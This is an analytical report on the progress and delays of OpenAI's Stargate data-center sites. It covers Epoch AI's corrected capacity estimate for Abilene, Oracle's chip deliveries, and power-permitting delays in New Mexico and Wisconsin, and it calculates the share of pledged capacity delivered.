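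During the summer, Epoch AI's estimate was probably too low. A satellite image from late July showed the last four buildings roofed, with interior work still under way, so Epoch AI left its figure at 412 megawatts until Oracle's statement on September 10. Oracle had been delivering chips all summer, so the true figure must have passed 412 megawatts well before then. A timeline that moves in steps of one or two buildings can be off by 100 megawatts or more on any given day.

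Epoch AI's date for the November step is slightly inconsistent with its own timeline. On March 24, 2026, Building 8 looked roughly as Building 3 had in September 2025. Epoch AI reasoned that Building 3 had started operating in April, seven months after the earlier image, so Building 8 should be operating by early November. But its timeline now has Building 3 starting around May 23, nearly eight months after that image. By the same reasoning, Building 8 should be operating by about November 18.

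Chip deliveries suggest a similar date. The last two buildings together need about 100,000 chips, and Oracle delivered 131,000 at Abilene in the quarter that ended in August. At that rate, 100,000 chips would take ten weeks, so Oracle would finish around November 19, counting from September 10.

On November 20, Oracle described the campus as "nearly complete" but gave no figure. The phrase could mean that a single data hall was left to fill or that most of a building was still empty. It could also refer to construction work unrelated to chips. Even so, if Oracle had delivered all eight buildings by November 1, it would have had good reason to say so, particularly in a statement meant to reassure investors. It is safest to treat 618 megawatts as confirmed and 824 as likely by the end of the year. Oracle's results for the quarter that ended on November 30 should settle the matter if they include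 a new figure for Abilene.

### How Epoch AI came to halve its estimate

Epoch AI's survey of the Stargate sites, published on April 17, 2026, put 0.6 gigawatts in operation at Abilene, which corresponds to four buildings. Two pieces of evidence appeared to support that figure, but both were misleading. The most recent satellite image, from March 24, showed Buildings 3 and 4 looking complete, and the date in the state filing for Building 4 had passed.

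Five days later Oracle posted that 200 megawatts were operational at Abilene. On April 23, Epoch AI cut its estimate to 0.3 gigawatts and moved the campus's expected completion from the third quarter of 2026 to the fourth.

Oracle's figure of 0.2 gigawatts fits the IT power of two buildings, while the survey uses facility power, which is about 0.3 gigawatts for the same two. The original estimate of 0.6 gigawatts was therefore double the correct figure, although comparing it directly with Oracle's would make it seem three times too high.

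The revised survey gives Abilene's current capacity as 0.3 gigawatts, but one uncorrected sentence still describes an estimated four of the eight buildings as operational. Anyone quoting that building count would repeat the mistake Epoch AI had just fixed elsewhere.

What misled Epoch AI was the time it takes to fill a finished building with chips and get them working. That time has varied a good deal at Abilene:

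| Building | How it looked from above | Running by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nearly finished, chillers in place, June 28, 2025 | Sept 26, 2025 | 3 months |
| 3 | All power and cooling equipment in place, Jan 15, 2026 | About May 23, 2026 | Just over 4 months |
| 5 and 6 | Roofed, interior work under way, July 28, 2026 | Sept 10, 2026 | 6 weeks or less |

Several of these dates are estimates, so the gaps are approximate, but they suggest that a building that looks finished in a satellite image is probably between six weeks and four months from running. It shouldn't count as running until a company says it is or that time has passed. The March image did give Epoch AI a hint that Buildings 3 and 4 weren't running yet, since fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the two buildings already in use.

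Counting buildings too early inflates the estimate more when few are already running. In April, when only two were operating, counting two more too early doubled the estimate. The same mistake in September would have raised it by a third.

### Checking the megawatts against the chips

Oracle has also reported chip deliveries at Abilene, which can be used to check its capacity figures. In December 2025, Magouyrk told analysts that Oracle had delivered more than 96,000 Nvidia GB200s there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle reportedly delays several new OpenAI data centers because of shortages*. Oracle's later statements imply about 69,000 more chips between March and May 2026, then 131,000 between June and August. There is no figure for the winter quarter, but Oracle was still reporting two operational buildings in March, so it probably delivered few chips in that period.

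At 50,000 chips per building, the full campus will hold 400,000. The next table compares the running total of chips with the share of the campus that Oracle said it had delivered.

| Date | Chips delivered, running total | Share of 400,000 | Share of capacity, according to Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 96,000 | 24% | Not stated |
| End of May 2026 | About 165,000 | 41% | 42% (June) |
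| End of August 2026 | About 296,000 | 74% | 75% (September 10) |

The match is very close, though every figure comes from Oracle, so it isn't independent confirmation. It does help show what "delivered" means. If Oracle had been counting empty buildings as delivered, its share of capacity would have been well ahead of the chips. The two rise together, which supports Epoch AI's assumption that delivered capacity has its chips in place. Magouyrk also said that acceptance, the customer's check that new equipment works, now takes only 24 hours (Kovar, 2026, *Oracle Turns Up The AI Heat With Cloud Infrastructure Boom, Agentic Apps*), so little time should pass between delivery and use.

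The totals also indicate that Oracle was counting single chips when it reported 96,000 GB200s. If it had meant two-chip modules, they would have filled nearly four buildings in December, three months before Oracle said two were operational.

### Why the 850 megawatts don't belong to Stargate

Alongside the Abilene figures, Oracle (2026) announced that it had delivered 850 megawatts of data-center capacity during the quarter, with more than 300,000 chips. The figure covers all of Oracle's AI customers, and Oracle doesn't break it down by customer, so Stargate's share is unknown. In June Oracle wrote that four customers had each signed contracts worth more than $8 billion in a single quarter, and that it continually moves capacity between customers.

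Abilene will have 824 megawatts of IT power when all eight buildings are full, so Oracle can't have delivered 850 megawatts there in three months.

Two estimates put Abilene's share of the 850 megawatts at about 270. At the campus's rate of 103 megawatts for 50,000 chips, the 131,000 chips that arrived in the quarter would need about 270 megawatts. The rise from 42% of the campus in June to 75% in September comes to 272 megawatts. According to Kovar, Magouyrk told analysts that Oracle's other four Stargate sites, in Shackelford County, New Mexico, Wisconsin and Michigan, delivered no capacity in the quarter. Stargate sites therefore accounted for a little under a third of the 850 megawatts.

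The remaining 580 megawatts can't be assigned to anyone in particular, and they may not be measured the same way as Abilene's. Spread over the roughly 170,000 other chips, they come to 3.4 kilowatts per chip, compared with 2.1 at Abilene. Oracle's company-wide figure may include cooling, or capacity for equipment other than AI chips. That is a reason to calculate Stargate's total by adding up individual sites rather than deriving it from Oracle's.

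### The other six sites

Four of the remaining sites are Oracle's, and Magouyrk's answer to the analysts means that none of them had delivered any capacity by the end of August. Oracle has made no such statement about Milam County or Lordstown, which are SoftBank's. The evidence for those two is older and consists mostly of satellite images.

| Site | Latest evidence | State of the site | Capacity delivered |
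|---|---|---|---|
| Shackelford County, Texas | Oracle, Nov 20, 2026 | First racks due in the coming weeks | None reported |
| Milam County, Texas | Satellite image, March 2026 | First building partly framed and roofed | None reported |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | Satellite image, June 2026 | Structural work, no finished roofs | None |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Oracle, September 2026 | Under construction, grid connection still seeking approval | None |
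| Saline Township, Michigan | Oracle, undated, probably autumn 2026 | First building enclosed, electrical systems in testing | None |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Satellite image, February 2026 | Some land cleared | None reported |

The Shackelford County site is the closest to running. In June, Oracle reported that 115 megawatts of power were available there, more than a month ahead of schedule. That figure covers only the electricity supply, and it is less than the 140 megawatts of IT power that Epoch AI expects a single building to have. On November 20, Oracle wrote that the handover of racks with Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips was "on track for the coming weeks". This is a forecast, so the site's delivered capacity should stay at zero until Oracle reports the handover.

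The published dates for Shackelford's first building seem to conflict. Vantage promised a handover in late 2026, while in June Oracle expected deliveries to begin in the first half of 2027. The state filing lists February 15, 2027 as the end of construction, and Epoch AI uses that date to estimate full operation in August 2027.

Abilene suggests how these dates could fit together. Racks started arriving there in June 2025, although interior work on the first building was due to last until September, and the building took about three months to fill. Oracle can also hand over the first racks at Shackelford before the building is finished. If it does, a December handover would mean that a few racks were working in a building that could take months to fill. Any capacity recorded at that point should be based on a reported number of megawatts or chips, and the first racks alone wouldn't justify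 adding 140 megawatts.

Milam County is harder to judge. A state filing listed the first building as due by October 2026, and SB Energy describes the campus as a "fast-build" site. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* was updated in July, but its latest image dates from March and shows a building still getting its frame and roof. Neither SB Energy nor OpenAI appears to have said whether the building met its October date.

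Even if the building is handed over on time, it might not be running by December. At the pace seen in Abilene, chips would start working between late November and February. Zero is therefore the most likely figure for Milam, but it is less certain than the zeros for Oracle's sites. A new satellite image would rule the building out if it showed no chillers, and would suggest it was nearly ready if it showed a full set.

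Epoch AI's date for the whole Milam campus, the end of 2028, is its own estimate, not the builder's schedule. Earlier data centers have typically taken 2 to 2.5 years from land clearing to 1 gigawatt, which would put Milam at about the start of 2028. Epoch AI added a year because delays are more common than early finishes.

The images of the New Mexico campus rule out running capacity as of June. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* describes earthworks and structural work on the main buildings, with no completed roofs and no sign of active cooling. The campus is unlikely to have started running since then. In September, Oracle sent the campus's developer a notice of force majeure (the contract term for events outside a party's control) over energy delays, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*.

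Construction at the Michigan site has moved faster than its place in most lists suggests. In March, satellite images showed foundation work for the first building. Oracle now says that building is fully enclosed, all 18 transmission towers are complete, and the main electrical systems are being installed and tested. In June, Oracle expected to have the core of the site's network in place by the end of 2026 and to begin delivering capacity in the second half of 2027.

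Oracle gave the same starting date for Wisconsin. But that campus will draw power from the grid, and in September Oracle was still supporting a revised application to connect it. In February, Epoch AI found some cleared land at Lordstown but no large-scale data-center construction. The site is mainly a factory for AI servers and data-center equipment, so activity there isn't necessarily progress on the data center.

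### What OpenAI runs elsewhere

Besides using Stargate, OpenAI rents computing from Amazon and CoreWeave, but the published terms don't show how much of it is running. Some of the 580 megawatts that Oracle delivered outside Abilene last summer may also serve OpenAI. The 618 megawatts at Abilene are therefore a minimum for OpenAI's total, which could be much higher.

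## Judging which sites are late

By late 2026, six of the seven Stargate sites had delivered nothing, as far as outsiders could tell. Most of the six had no capacity due yet, so that alone doesn't make them late. A site is late if a promised date has passed or moved. New Mexico and Wisconsin have lost time because their buildings are going up faster than officials are approving their power. The Milam County campus will probably miss OpenAI's original date by most of a year or more. OpenAI expected the Lordstown data center to be operational in 2026, which now looks very unlikely. Shackelford County and Michigan show no clear delay. OpenAI gave up an expansion at Abilene, but the original campus is close to schedule.

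### What to record for each site

The record for a site starts with the first promised date, the capacity promised by that date and the milestone the date refers to. A large campus passes several milestones, often many months apart, so comparing dates for different milestones can make a site look late when it is on schedule. Vantage's "late 2026" for Shackelford County refers to the handover of a building, while Oracle's "second half of 2027" for Michigan refers to the first capacity for OpenAI.

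The next step is to find the current date for the same capacity and the same milestone. The slippage is the time between the two dates. The source of the new date matters because a builder's filing is firmer evidence than an analyst's estimate. Epoch AI projects that five of the seven sites will be complete in the fourth quarter of 2028. That projection can serve as a current date if no company has given one, but missing it wouldn't mean that a company had broken a commitment.

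The last item is the company's reply, which may cover only one of the milestones. For example, a company asked about the power supply may say only that construction is on schedule.

Headlines use "delayed" and "scrapped" for several kinds of change, which affect the ledger of pledges differently:

| Change | What happens to the capacity |
|---|---|
| Delayed first building | It stays in the ledger. The first delivery moves, but the builder may still finish the campus on time. |
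| Delayed completion | It stays in the ledger. Some chips may arrive on time, but the full amount comes later. |
| Relocation | It leaves the old site, and returns to the ledger only when OpenAI names a new one. |
| Cancellation | It leaves the ledger for good. |

### New Mexico: finished buildings without gas

Project Jupiter, the campus in Doña Ana County, will have four very large buildings. It is due to come online in 2028, according to Wheatley. The June satellite image showed no finished roofs, but construction has moved quickly since then. A photograph in Searchlight New Mexico's *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (2026) shows crews working near the cooling equipment by mid-October. In early November the site had constructed buildings that still had no power, according to Gentin's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project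 Jupiter* (2026).

The original plan was to generate electricity on site with gas turbines. In April 2026, Oracle and one of the developers, BorderPlex Digital Assets, switched to Bloom Energy fuel cells, which produce electricity from natural gas through a chemical reaction. The fuel cells need about as steady a gas supply as turbines, and that gas was to come through a new pipeline, Green Chile. The pipeline is only about 17 miles long, but it crosses land the state holds in trust.

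New Mexico's land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, refused the pipeline's route in March 2026 and again in mid-July, citing water use and emissions. On August 14, Transwestern, the company behind the pipeline, told federal regulators that it now expected to start service on February 1, 2027, instead of August 15, 2026, a delay of five and a half months for the gas supply (Stan, 2026, *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year*).

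SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers, had already estimated in July that the gas problem could delay the project by one to two years. The Russian technology site ServerNews sets out its reasoning in ServerNews' *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные* (2026), whose title means "Four plan Bs, and all of them failures". The four alternatives were these:

- **A fast federal review.** Transwestern had applied under a simplified procedure that lets construction go ahead if nobody objects within 60 days. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) raised objections, and the time for resolving them ran out on May 13. A full review takes 18 to 24 months.
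- **An exemption from federal review.** Some pipelines that operate within a single state don't need FERC's permission, but Transwestern conceded that this one doesn't qualify.
- **A route around state land.** The preferred detour had been rejected, and a landowner on another refused permission. Nobody had surveyed or costed a third.
- **Liquefied gas by truck.** Trucks could supply enough gas for 100 to 200 megawatts at best, and each 100 megawatts would take about 55 tankers a day.

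If the full federal review began when the simplified procedure failed, it would end between November 2027 and May 2028, 15 to 21 months after the pipeline was originally due to open. Transwestern would then still have to build the pipeline. This timeline fits SemiAnalysis's estimate much better than it fits Transwestern's new date of February 2027. Transwestern announced that date four weeks after SemiAnalysis's post, but it still had no approved route.

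Fuel delivered by truck could still run part of one building at the New Mexico site, so the site could deliver some capacity on time even if it is completed very late. Epoch AI estimates facility power at 2.2 gigawatts, or about 550 megawatts per building. Supplying the whole campus by truck would take over 1,200 tankers a day.

The fuel cells also need an air-quality permit. *Project Jupiter air quality hearing moved to September* (Bowling, 2026) reports that the public hearing was rescheduled at the end of July to September 14, a date environmental attorneys feared would rush the process. A court order then held up the case. On September 17 the state's Supreme Court unanimously lifted that stay and rejected an environmental group's challenge, according to *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit* (Salas, 2026).

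The project still didn't get a hearing after that victory. In late October, Searchlight New Mexico's *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026) called the timeline unrealistic and reported that neither the state's Environment Department nor the hearing officer would make an official decision on it. Days later, the state and the developers jointly asked to postpone the hearing. The developers had not previously said they wanted more time, Gentin reports. An approved pipeline would therefore not be enough for the campus to start operating.

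### What the force majeure notice does

Oracle's force majeure notice to the developer, which Bloomberg reported on September 24, doesn't cancel the site or change its date. A force majeure clause excuses a party from obligations it can't meet because of events outside its control. According to Wheatley, Oracle wants to be able to delay its lease payments if the campus isn't online by the 2028 target, but isn't trying to get out of the lease. *Oracle force majeure on US data center showcases AI infrastructure risks* (Rao, 2026) attributes the notice to delayed power permits.

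Oracle replied that "Project Jupiter remains on our planned schedule". Blue Owl said the notice, which its subsidiary received, didn't change the financial commitments to the project.

A tenant can send such a notice and still expect to open on time. Contracts often require prompt notice of a disruption, so Oracle could lose its protection by waiting until 2028. But it would have had little reason to send the notice if it saw no real chance of missing the date. Stan reports that in May Oracle had told FERC that "time is of the essence" and that a delay would jeopardize the project's broader objectives. The pipeline then slipped by five and a half months, and Oracle told the press that the schedule hadn't changed. Oracle had an incentive to stress urgency to a regulator and to reassure investors, so neither statement is strong evidence.

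Oracle's schedule and SemiAnalysis's estimate may be compatible. If the delay of one to two years is counted from the pipeline's original date, gas would arrive between August 2027 and August 2028, and the campus could still open in 2028. If it is counted from the campus's own target, the campus would open in 2029 or 2030. I expect the first chips in 2028 at the earliest and wouldn't count on the full campus being ready that year. The formal record should list the power supply as late, by its builder's own account, and keep the campus's 2028 date, which Oracle hasn't withdrawn.

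### Wisconsin: a grid application that started again

In June 2026, Oracle expected the Port Washington campus to begin delivering capacity in the second half of 2027. The campus will draw power from the grid, which requires a new high-voltage line and five substations. American Transmission Company (ATC), which owns the transmission lines in that part of the state, applied for permission to build them in September 2025 and planned to serve the campus by December 2027.

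On August 6, 2026, Wisconsin's Public Service Commission ordered ATC to submit a new application. Wisconsin Watch (2026) reports that ATC had kept changing its routes and adding temporary lines, until staff and consumer advocates could no longer tell what the project involved or would cost. ATC's lawyers said the revisions were routine. One commissioner called starting over the "least-bad option". The decision was probably the first such order in the commission's history.

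ATC filed a revised application in mid-September, Kiefer (2026) reports in *ATC restarts push for grid upgrades serving Port Washington data center*. The Chinese financial journalist 张 reports in *美国反对浪潮加剧！甲骨文又一巨型数据中心或因“通不了电”搁浅* that the project's estimated cost had risen from $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion before to $2.48 billion to $2.72 billion. Oracle has agreed to pay about $1.1 billion of the new total for equipment to stabilize the grid, which suggests it still wants the site.

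The same article gives three scenarios from Aterio, a firm that researches data centers:

| Aterio's scenario | Partial power | Full power |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | October 2027 | August 2028 |
| Base | December 2027 | October 2028 |
| Delayed | June 2028 | April 2029 |

These dates follow from the legal timetable. The commission had until October 19, 2026 to rule on whether the new application was complete. It then has 180 days to decide, and can extend that by another 180. After approval, ATC must give six months' notice before building. A decision in 180 days would come in April 2027, so work could begin in October 2027. Aterio's base scenario has partial power two months after that and full power after a year.

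But Aterio also found that the commission had extended its review in every comparable case, and that similar lines took 355 to 358 days to approve. At that pace, the decision would come in October 2027 and construction would begin in April 2028. Aterio's delayed scenario follows this schedule, with the same building times. Its dates are the better ones to record, even though Aterio labeled a different scenario as its base case. Full power would then arrive 16 months after ATC's original date, and the first power from the grid at least six months after Oracle's target for its first delivery.

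Oracle could still meet that target with temporary power. Construction won't hold it back, since crews had finished the structure of two buildings by October. 张 reports that Oracle did not publicly respond to Aterio's findings.

In July, the local utility, We Energies, told investors that the project remained on schedule. That statement is easy to misuse. Wisconsin Watch's *We Energies says Oracle dispute won’t derail Port Washington data center* (2026) shows that the utility was responding to a separate dispute, and the commission had not yet restarted the grid application.

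That dispute is over a Wisconsin rule that requires large data-center customers with a credit rating below A- to guarantee their power costs. Oracle, which is rated BBB-, has challenged the rule. It stated in an affidavit that it would have to post a letter of credit of more than $7 billion, which could cost more than $100 million a year, according to The Next Web's *Oracle says one AI data centre could cost it a $7bn power*. The guarantee adds cost and risk, but it hasn't pushed back any date, so it doesn't count as a delay.

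### Abilene: an expansion that went elsewhere

At Abilene, the original campus and the expansion need separate entries. When Epoch AI corrected its April count, it moved its projected completion of the eight original buildings from the third quarter of 2026 to the fourth, but no company had announced a new date. If Oracle finishes by the end of the year, the buildings will be about three months late even by Epoch's first projection.

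Epoch AI reports that OpenAI had planned to expand the Abilene campus to 2.1 gigawatts but decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then partnered with Crusoe to take the adjacent 900-megawatt site, which is exactly the size of the planned expansion beyond Abilene's existing 1.2 gigawatts. In its September 2025 announcement, OpenAI gave the potential expansion as 600 megawatts, which may be the same project measured in IT power. At Abilene's ratio of facility power to IT power, 600 megawatts of IT power would need about 860 megawatts of facility power.

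OpenAI described this as a relocation but named no new site, so for now it belongs in the ledger as a loss. If the capacity goes to a campus that opens in 2028 or later, it will also arrive later than it might have at Abilene, where the developer already had crews and power. The delay can't be calculated because OpenAI hadn't published a date for the expansion.

In satellite images, the new buildings next to the original eight will look like an extension of Stargate, but they will be part of a Microsoft project.

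### Michigan, Shackelford, Milam and Lordstown

Michigan has the cleanest record of the unfinished sites. In December 2025, state regulators unanimously approved the local utility's plan to power the 1.4-gigawatt campus, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle, OpenAI Approved to Power Michigan Data Center* (2025). In February 2026, the state's attorney general, Dana Nessel, asked the regulators to reconsider, arguing that the approval didn't do enough to protect the utility's other customers, as Bloomberg's *Michigan AG Urges Revisit on Oracle Data Center Power Plan* (2026) reports. Her request doesn't appear to have slowed construction.

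According to 张, the bank Barclays expects the first delivery in Michigan by the end of 2026. Oracle expects to begin delivering in the second half of 2027. Barclays may mean the developer's handover to Oracle, in which case neither date has changed. If nothing is running at the site in January 2027, that won't be evidence of a delay.

Shackelford County may even be slightly early, since Oracle's November forecast gave an earlier date for the first racks than its June forecast. Vantage promised to hand over the first building in late 2026, and that deadline hadn't passed by early December. But the state filing lists construction as ending in February, so the building may be a month or two late even if the first racks are on time.

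Milam County looks worse. In September 2025, OpenAI wrote that Milam and Lordstown could reach a combined 1.5 gigawatts in 18 months, or by about March 2027. Milam accounts for 1.2 of those gigawatts. At the usual pace for large data centers, it would reach full size around the start of 2028, about ten months late. Under Epoch AI's more cautious estimate of late 2028, it would be about 21 months late.

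Milam's delay could be longer than New Mexico's, although ServerNews called New Mexico the most delayed Stargate site in July. OpenAI presented the 18 months as a possibility, so missing it is less serious than missing a firm deadline. But it was the only date OpenAI gave for Milam when it announced the site, and it was fast compared with other projects of that size.

Lordstown was due even earlier. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that the data center there was on track to be operational in 2026. Epoch AI lists its completion date as unknown and expects at most 0.3 gigawatts there. The town has since banned future data centers, though it isn't clear whether the ban affects this one. Only cleared land was visible in February, so Lordstown will very probably miss both 2026 and the March 2027 date for its full capacity, but nobody has announced a cancellation.

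### Did Oracle's sites slip from 2027 to 2028?

In December 2025, Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that Oracle had delayed the completion of some of its data centers for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028, largely because of labor and material shortages. Oracle denied the report and said that no site it needed to meet its contractual commitments had been delayed.

The report can't be checked site by site because it omits the sites' names and capacities, but later evidence supports its claim about 2028. In June 2026, Oracle forecast that the Michigan and Wisconsin sites would deliver their first capacity in the second half of 2027. Abilene took about 14 months to go from one running building to eight, so a campus that starts in late 2027 will almost certainly finish in 2028 or later.

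It is harder to show that the date was ever 2027. The best evidence is ATC's application, in which the company planned to have the grid ready for the Wisconsin campus by December 2027. This suggests that at least one site had a target date around the end of that year, although power can be available well before all the chips are installed.

Oracle's denial covers only the sites it needs to meet its contracts, and the dates in those contracts aren't public. An internal target could have moved from 2027 to 2028 while the contractual date was 2028 all along. Most likely, Bloomberg was right about when the sites would finish, and Oracle's contracts allowed enough time for it to deny a breach. This isn't enough evidence to add a year of delay to any particular site.

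### How much a late site matters in a phased buildout

On September 10, two weeks before news of the force majeure notice, an analyst asked Magouyrk about the effect of delays in Wisconsin and New Mexico. Kovar reports that Magouyrk didn't dispute the delays. He argued that large sites come online over many quarters, so a delay at one doesn't cause a massive shortfall in a single quarter. He added that infrastructure builders call it a "bad plan" to depend on every deliverable arriving on time.

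The argument works well for short delays. Suppose a 1-gigawatt campus is due to add 125 megawatts per quarter for two years. If every phase is six months late, the campus is never more than 250 megawatts behind its plan. If every phase is two years late, it is 1 gigawatt behind on the day it should have been finished. With delays as long as those SemiAnalysis and Aterio describe, phasing spreads the shortfall over time but doesn't keep it small.

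A plan that allows for some late sites also needs other sites to make up the shortfall. New Mexico and Wisconsin account for 3.5 of the 6.9 gigawatts of facility power planned at Oracle's four unfinished Stargate sites, so delays at both would affect about half of that capacity. That would be harder to absorb than a delay at one campus in four. Oracle has other data centers, though, and says it moves capacity between customers, so it may have spare capacity that outsiders can't see.

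After the New Mexico notice, the Barclays analyst Andrew Keches told clients that the problem wouldn't spread to other projects. Within about two weeks, Aterio warned about Wisconsin. Keches was right that a pipeline dispute in one state doesn't delay a substation in another, but neither campus can run at full size until a state official or commission approves its power supply. A late approval delays every building at once, so it does more damage than a late delivery of chips to one of them.

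### Promised dates, current dates and causes

The table uses companies' dates where they exist and labels the estimates.

| Site | First dated promise | Current date | Kind of change | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, original campus | 1.2 GW in the third quarter of 2026 (Epoch AI's projection) | Fourth quarter of 2026 (Epoch AI) | Slightly later completion | Epoch AI had overestimated progress |
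| Abilene, expansion | No date | None | Relocation, new site unnamed | OpenAI chose other locations |
| Shackelford County | First building handed over in late 2026 | First racks due in December 2026; building complete in February 2027 | Little or none | None reported |
| Doña Ana County | Gas by August 15, 2026; campus online in 2028 | Gas by February 1, 2027; Oracle keeps to its schedule | Delayed power; completion at risk | Refused pipeline route, pending air permit |
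| Milam County | 1.2 GW by about March 2027 | Start of 2028 at the usual pace; late 2028 (Epoch AI) | Delayed completion | None reported; ambitious original date |
| Port Washington | First delivery in the second half of 2027; full grid power by December 2027 | First grid power in June 2028; full power in April 2029 (Aterio's delayed scenario) | Delayed first building and completion | Restarted grid application |
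| Saline Township | First delivery in the second half of 2027 | Unchanged | None | None reported |
| Lordstown | Operational in 2026; up to 0.3 GW by about March 2027 | Unknown | Probable delay, unconfirmed | None reported |

The clearest recurring cause of delay is difficulty getting permission to supply power. It explains both well-documented delays, which affect over a third of the planned capacity at the seven sites. Generating power on site doesn't reliably avoid the problem. Texas approved Shackelford's gas engines while New Mexico was still holding up Jupiter's fuel cells, and Michigan approved a grid supply within months while Wisconsin made its applicant start again. The developer doesn't explain the difference either, since Vantage is building both Shackelford and the Wisconsin site, Port Washington.

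Projects outside Stargate have the same trouble. Occam Edge, a firm that analyzes infrastructure risk, tracks 12 projects with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity that rely mainly on their own power. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports recent setbacks among projects of this type. Axios wrote in July that the pipeline refusal could contribute to a years-long delay in New Mexico.

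Local opposition is another recurring problem, often through the permitting process. It has included a lawsuit in New Mexico, a ban in Lordstown, and objections from some members of the public at the Michigan campus's power hearing. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) describes shortages of skilled workers and equipment across the industry. Bloomberg's December 2025 report also gave these shortages as the explanation, but the evidence from individual Stargate sites points to power much more often.

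Satellite images give poor early warning of delay because a campus can appear on schedule from above while it waits for gas or a transmission line. The documents to watch are the utility commission's ruling on the new application in Wisconsin and the pipeline and air permit filings in New Mexico.

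## Calculating the share delivered

By September 10, 2026, Oracle had delivered about 9% of the capacity planned at the seven Stargate sites. If Abilene's last two buildings are now running too, the share is about 12%. But most of the planned capacity isn't due until 2027 or later. Between 75% and 100% of the capacity due by early December 2026 was running. The five sites that OpenAI first announced in September 2025 had delivered no capacity.

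### The share of each pledge

The share delivered is running capacity divided by pledged capacity. Abilene's confirmed running capacity is 618 megawatts of IT power, or 882 megawatts of facility power. The estimate for all eight buildings is 824 megawatts of IT power, or 1,176 megawatts of facility power.

| Pledge | Confirmed, IT power | Confirmed, facility power | Estimated, IT power | Estimated, facility power |
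|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly 7 GW (September 2025) | 9% | 13% | 12% | 17% |
| Seven named sites | 9% | 9% | 12% | 12–13% |
| 10 GW secured (April 2026) | 6% | 9% | 8% | 12% |

The highest estimate of the share delivered is 2.7 times the lowest. Using facility power instead of IT power multiplies the share by 1.43, as does dividing by the 7-gigawatt pledge instead of the 10-gigawatt one. Counting the last two buildings, which may not be running, multiplies it by 1.33.

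The choice of unit makes almost no difference in the middle row, because the pledge and the running capacity can be measured in the same unit there. Epoch AI's survey puts the seven sites at 9.3 to 9.6 gigawatts of facility power. For IT power, its site pages give 824 megawatts at Abilene, 1,400 at Shackelford County, 1,750 in New Mexico and 857 at Milam County. Its *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin* adds 902 megawatts and *OpenAI Stargate Michigan* adds 988, for a total of 6.7 gigawatts. Lordstown, which has no separate estimate, would add about 0.2 gigawatts at most.

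The New Mexico figure is less certain than the others. In April, Epoch AI listed the campus at 2.2 gigawatts of facility power. In July, it listed 1,750 megawatts of IT power, which is exactly what the campus's planned 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells would support at a 1.4 ratio of facility power to IT power. Using 2.45 gigawatts as the facility power would lower the delivered share by less than one percentage point.

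OpenAI didn't state a unit for its September 2025 total, but an Oracle fact sheet dated the same day may help identify it. OpenAI's figure of 5.5 gigawatts for its Oracle sites left out the original Abilene campus, but Oracle's version includes it, which makes the total easier to explain. Without the 600-megawatt Abilene expansion, Oracle's sites come to 4.9 gigawatts. SoftBank's sites bring that to 6.4 gigawatts, which leaves about half a gigawatt of OpenAI's total for CoreWeave.

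Epoch AI's estimates for the same four Oracle campuses also add up to 4.9 gigawatts of IT power, compared with 6.7 gigawatts of facility power. The September total was therefore probably mostly IT power, so the 9% and 12% in the first row are better estimates than the 13% and 17%. The 9% and 12% match the seven-site shares partly by coincidence, because the September total included CoreWeave but not Michigan.

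The share is about half as large when measured in computing power. Epoch AI's projections for the seven sites, leaving out Lordstown, come to 17.8 million H100-equivalents. Abilene's first six buildings have 764,000, or 4%, and all eight would have 6%. The share is lower because the later sites should get newer, more efficient chips.

The original pledge, made in January 2025, was for $500 billion rather than a number of gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of six Abilene buildings at $23.4 billion, about 5% of the pledge, and of all eight at $31.2 billion, about 6%.

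### Rented capacity has to be on both sides

Matching the units wouldn't fully correct the first and last rows of the table, because their pledges include computing that OpenAI rents from companies such as CoreWeave and Amazon outside the seven sites, while the running capacity covers only Abilene. Any rented capacity already in use should also be counted in the numerator.

Outsiders don't know how much rented capacity is running, but every 100 megawatts of it would add one percentage point to the share of the 10 gigawatts. If 400 megawatts were running at CoreWeave and Amazon, the confirmed share in IT power would rise from 6% to 10%. The figures in the last row are therefore minimums for OpenAI's progress on its whole pledge.

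The alternative is to remove rented capacity from the denominator. Subtracting Amazon's 2 gigawatts from the 10 leaves 8, but that still includes an unknown amount from CoreWeave. Adding up the seven named sites is cleaner, so their 9% and 12% are the best figures to quote.

New rental contracts make the mismatch worse. In November 2026, the cloud company TensorWave agreed to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of computing on AMD chips over six years (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*). The capacity will be spread over several American sites, according to Baxtel, a directory of data centers. The contract counts as a pledge of computing from a named supplier, but it should be left out of a calculation limited to the seven sites.

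### The sites first announced in September 2025

When OpenAI announced five new sites in September 2025, Abilene's eight buildings were already planned and one was running. Those five are all the named sites except Abilene and Saline Township. Together they should have 6.7 to 7.0 gigawatts of facility power, or about 5 gigawatts of IT power. None of that power had been delivered at the last confirmed count, and no company appears to have announced an opening since.

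This result is easy to misquote because the five sites' facility power is close to the "nearly 7 gigawatts" in OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI's figure included Abilene, so it would be wrong to say that none of the 7 gigawatts has been delivered.

The share delivered depends on whether we count signed leases or working chips. Oracle had finished leasing the additional 4.5 gigawatts it needed for OpenAI by March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports*. By the end of August, it had no working chips in any of that capacity.

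The figure of zero is least certain for Milam County, where construction of the first building was due to end on October 15, 2026, according to the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2026). But in its August 31 filing for a stock market listing, SB Energy expected its first data-center revenue to come from a different campus, in Austin, as quoted in Haaland's *SEC filings show that SB Energy is constructing a data center* (2026). That makes an early opening at Milam less likely. Baxtel still listed the Milam site as under construction in November.

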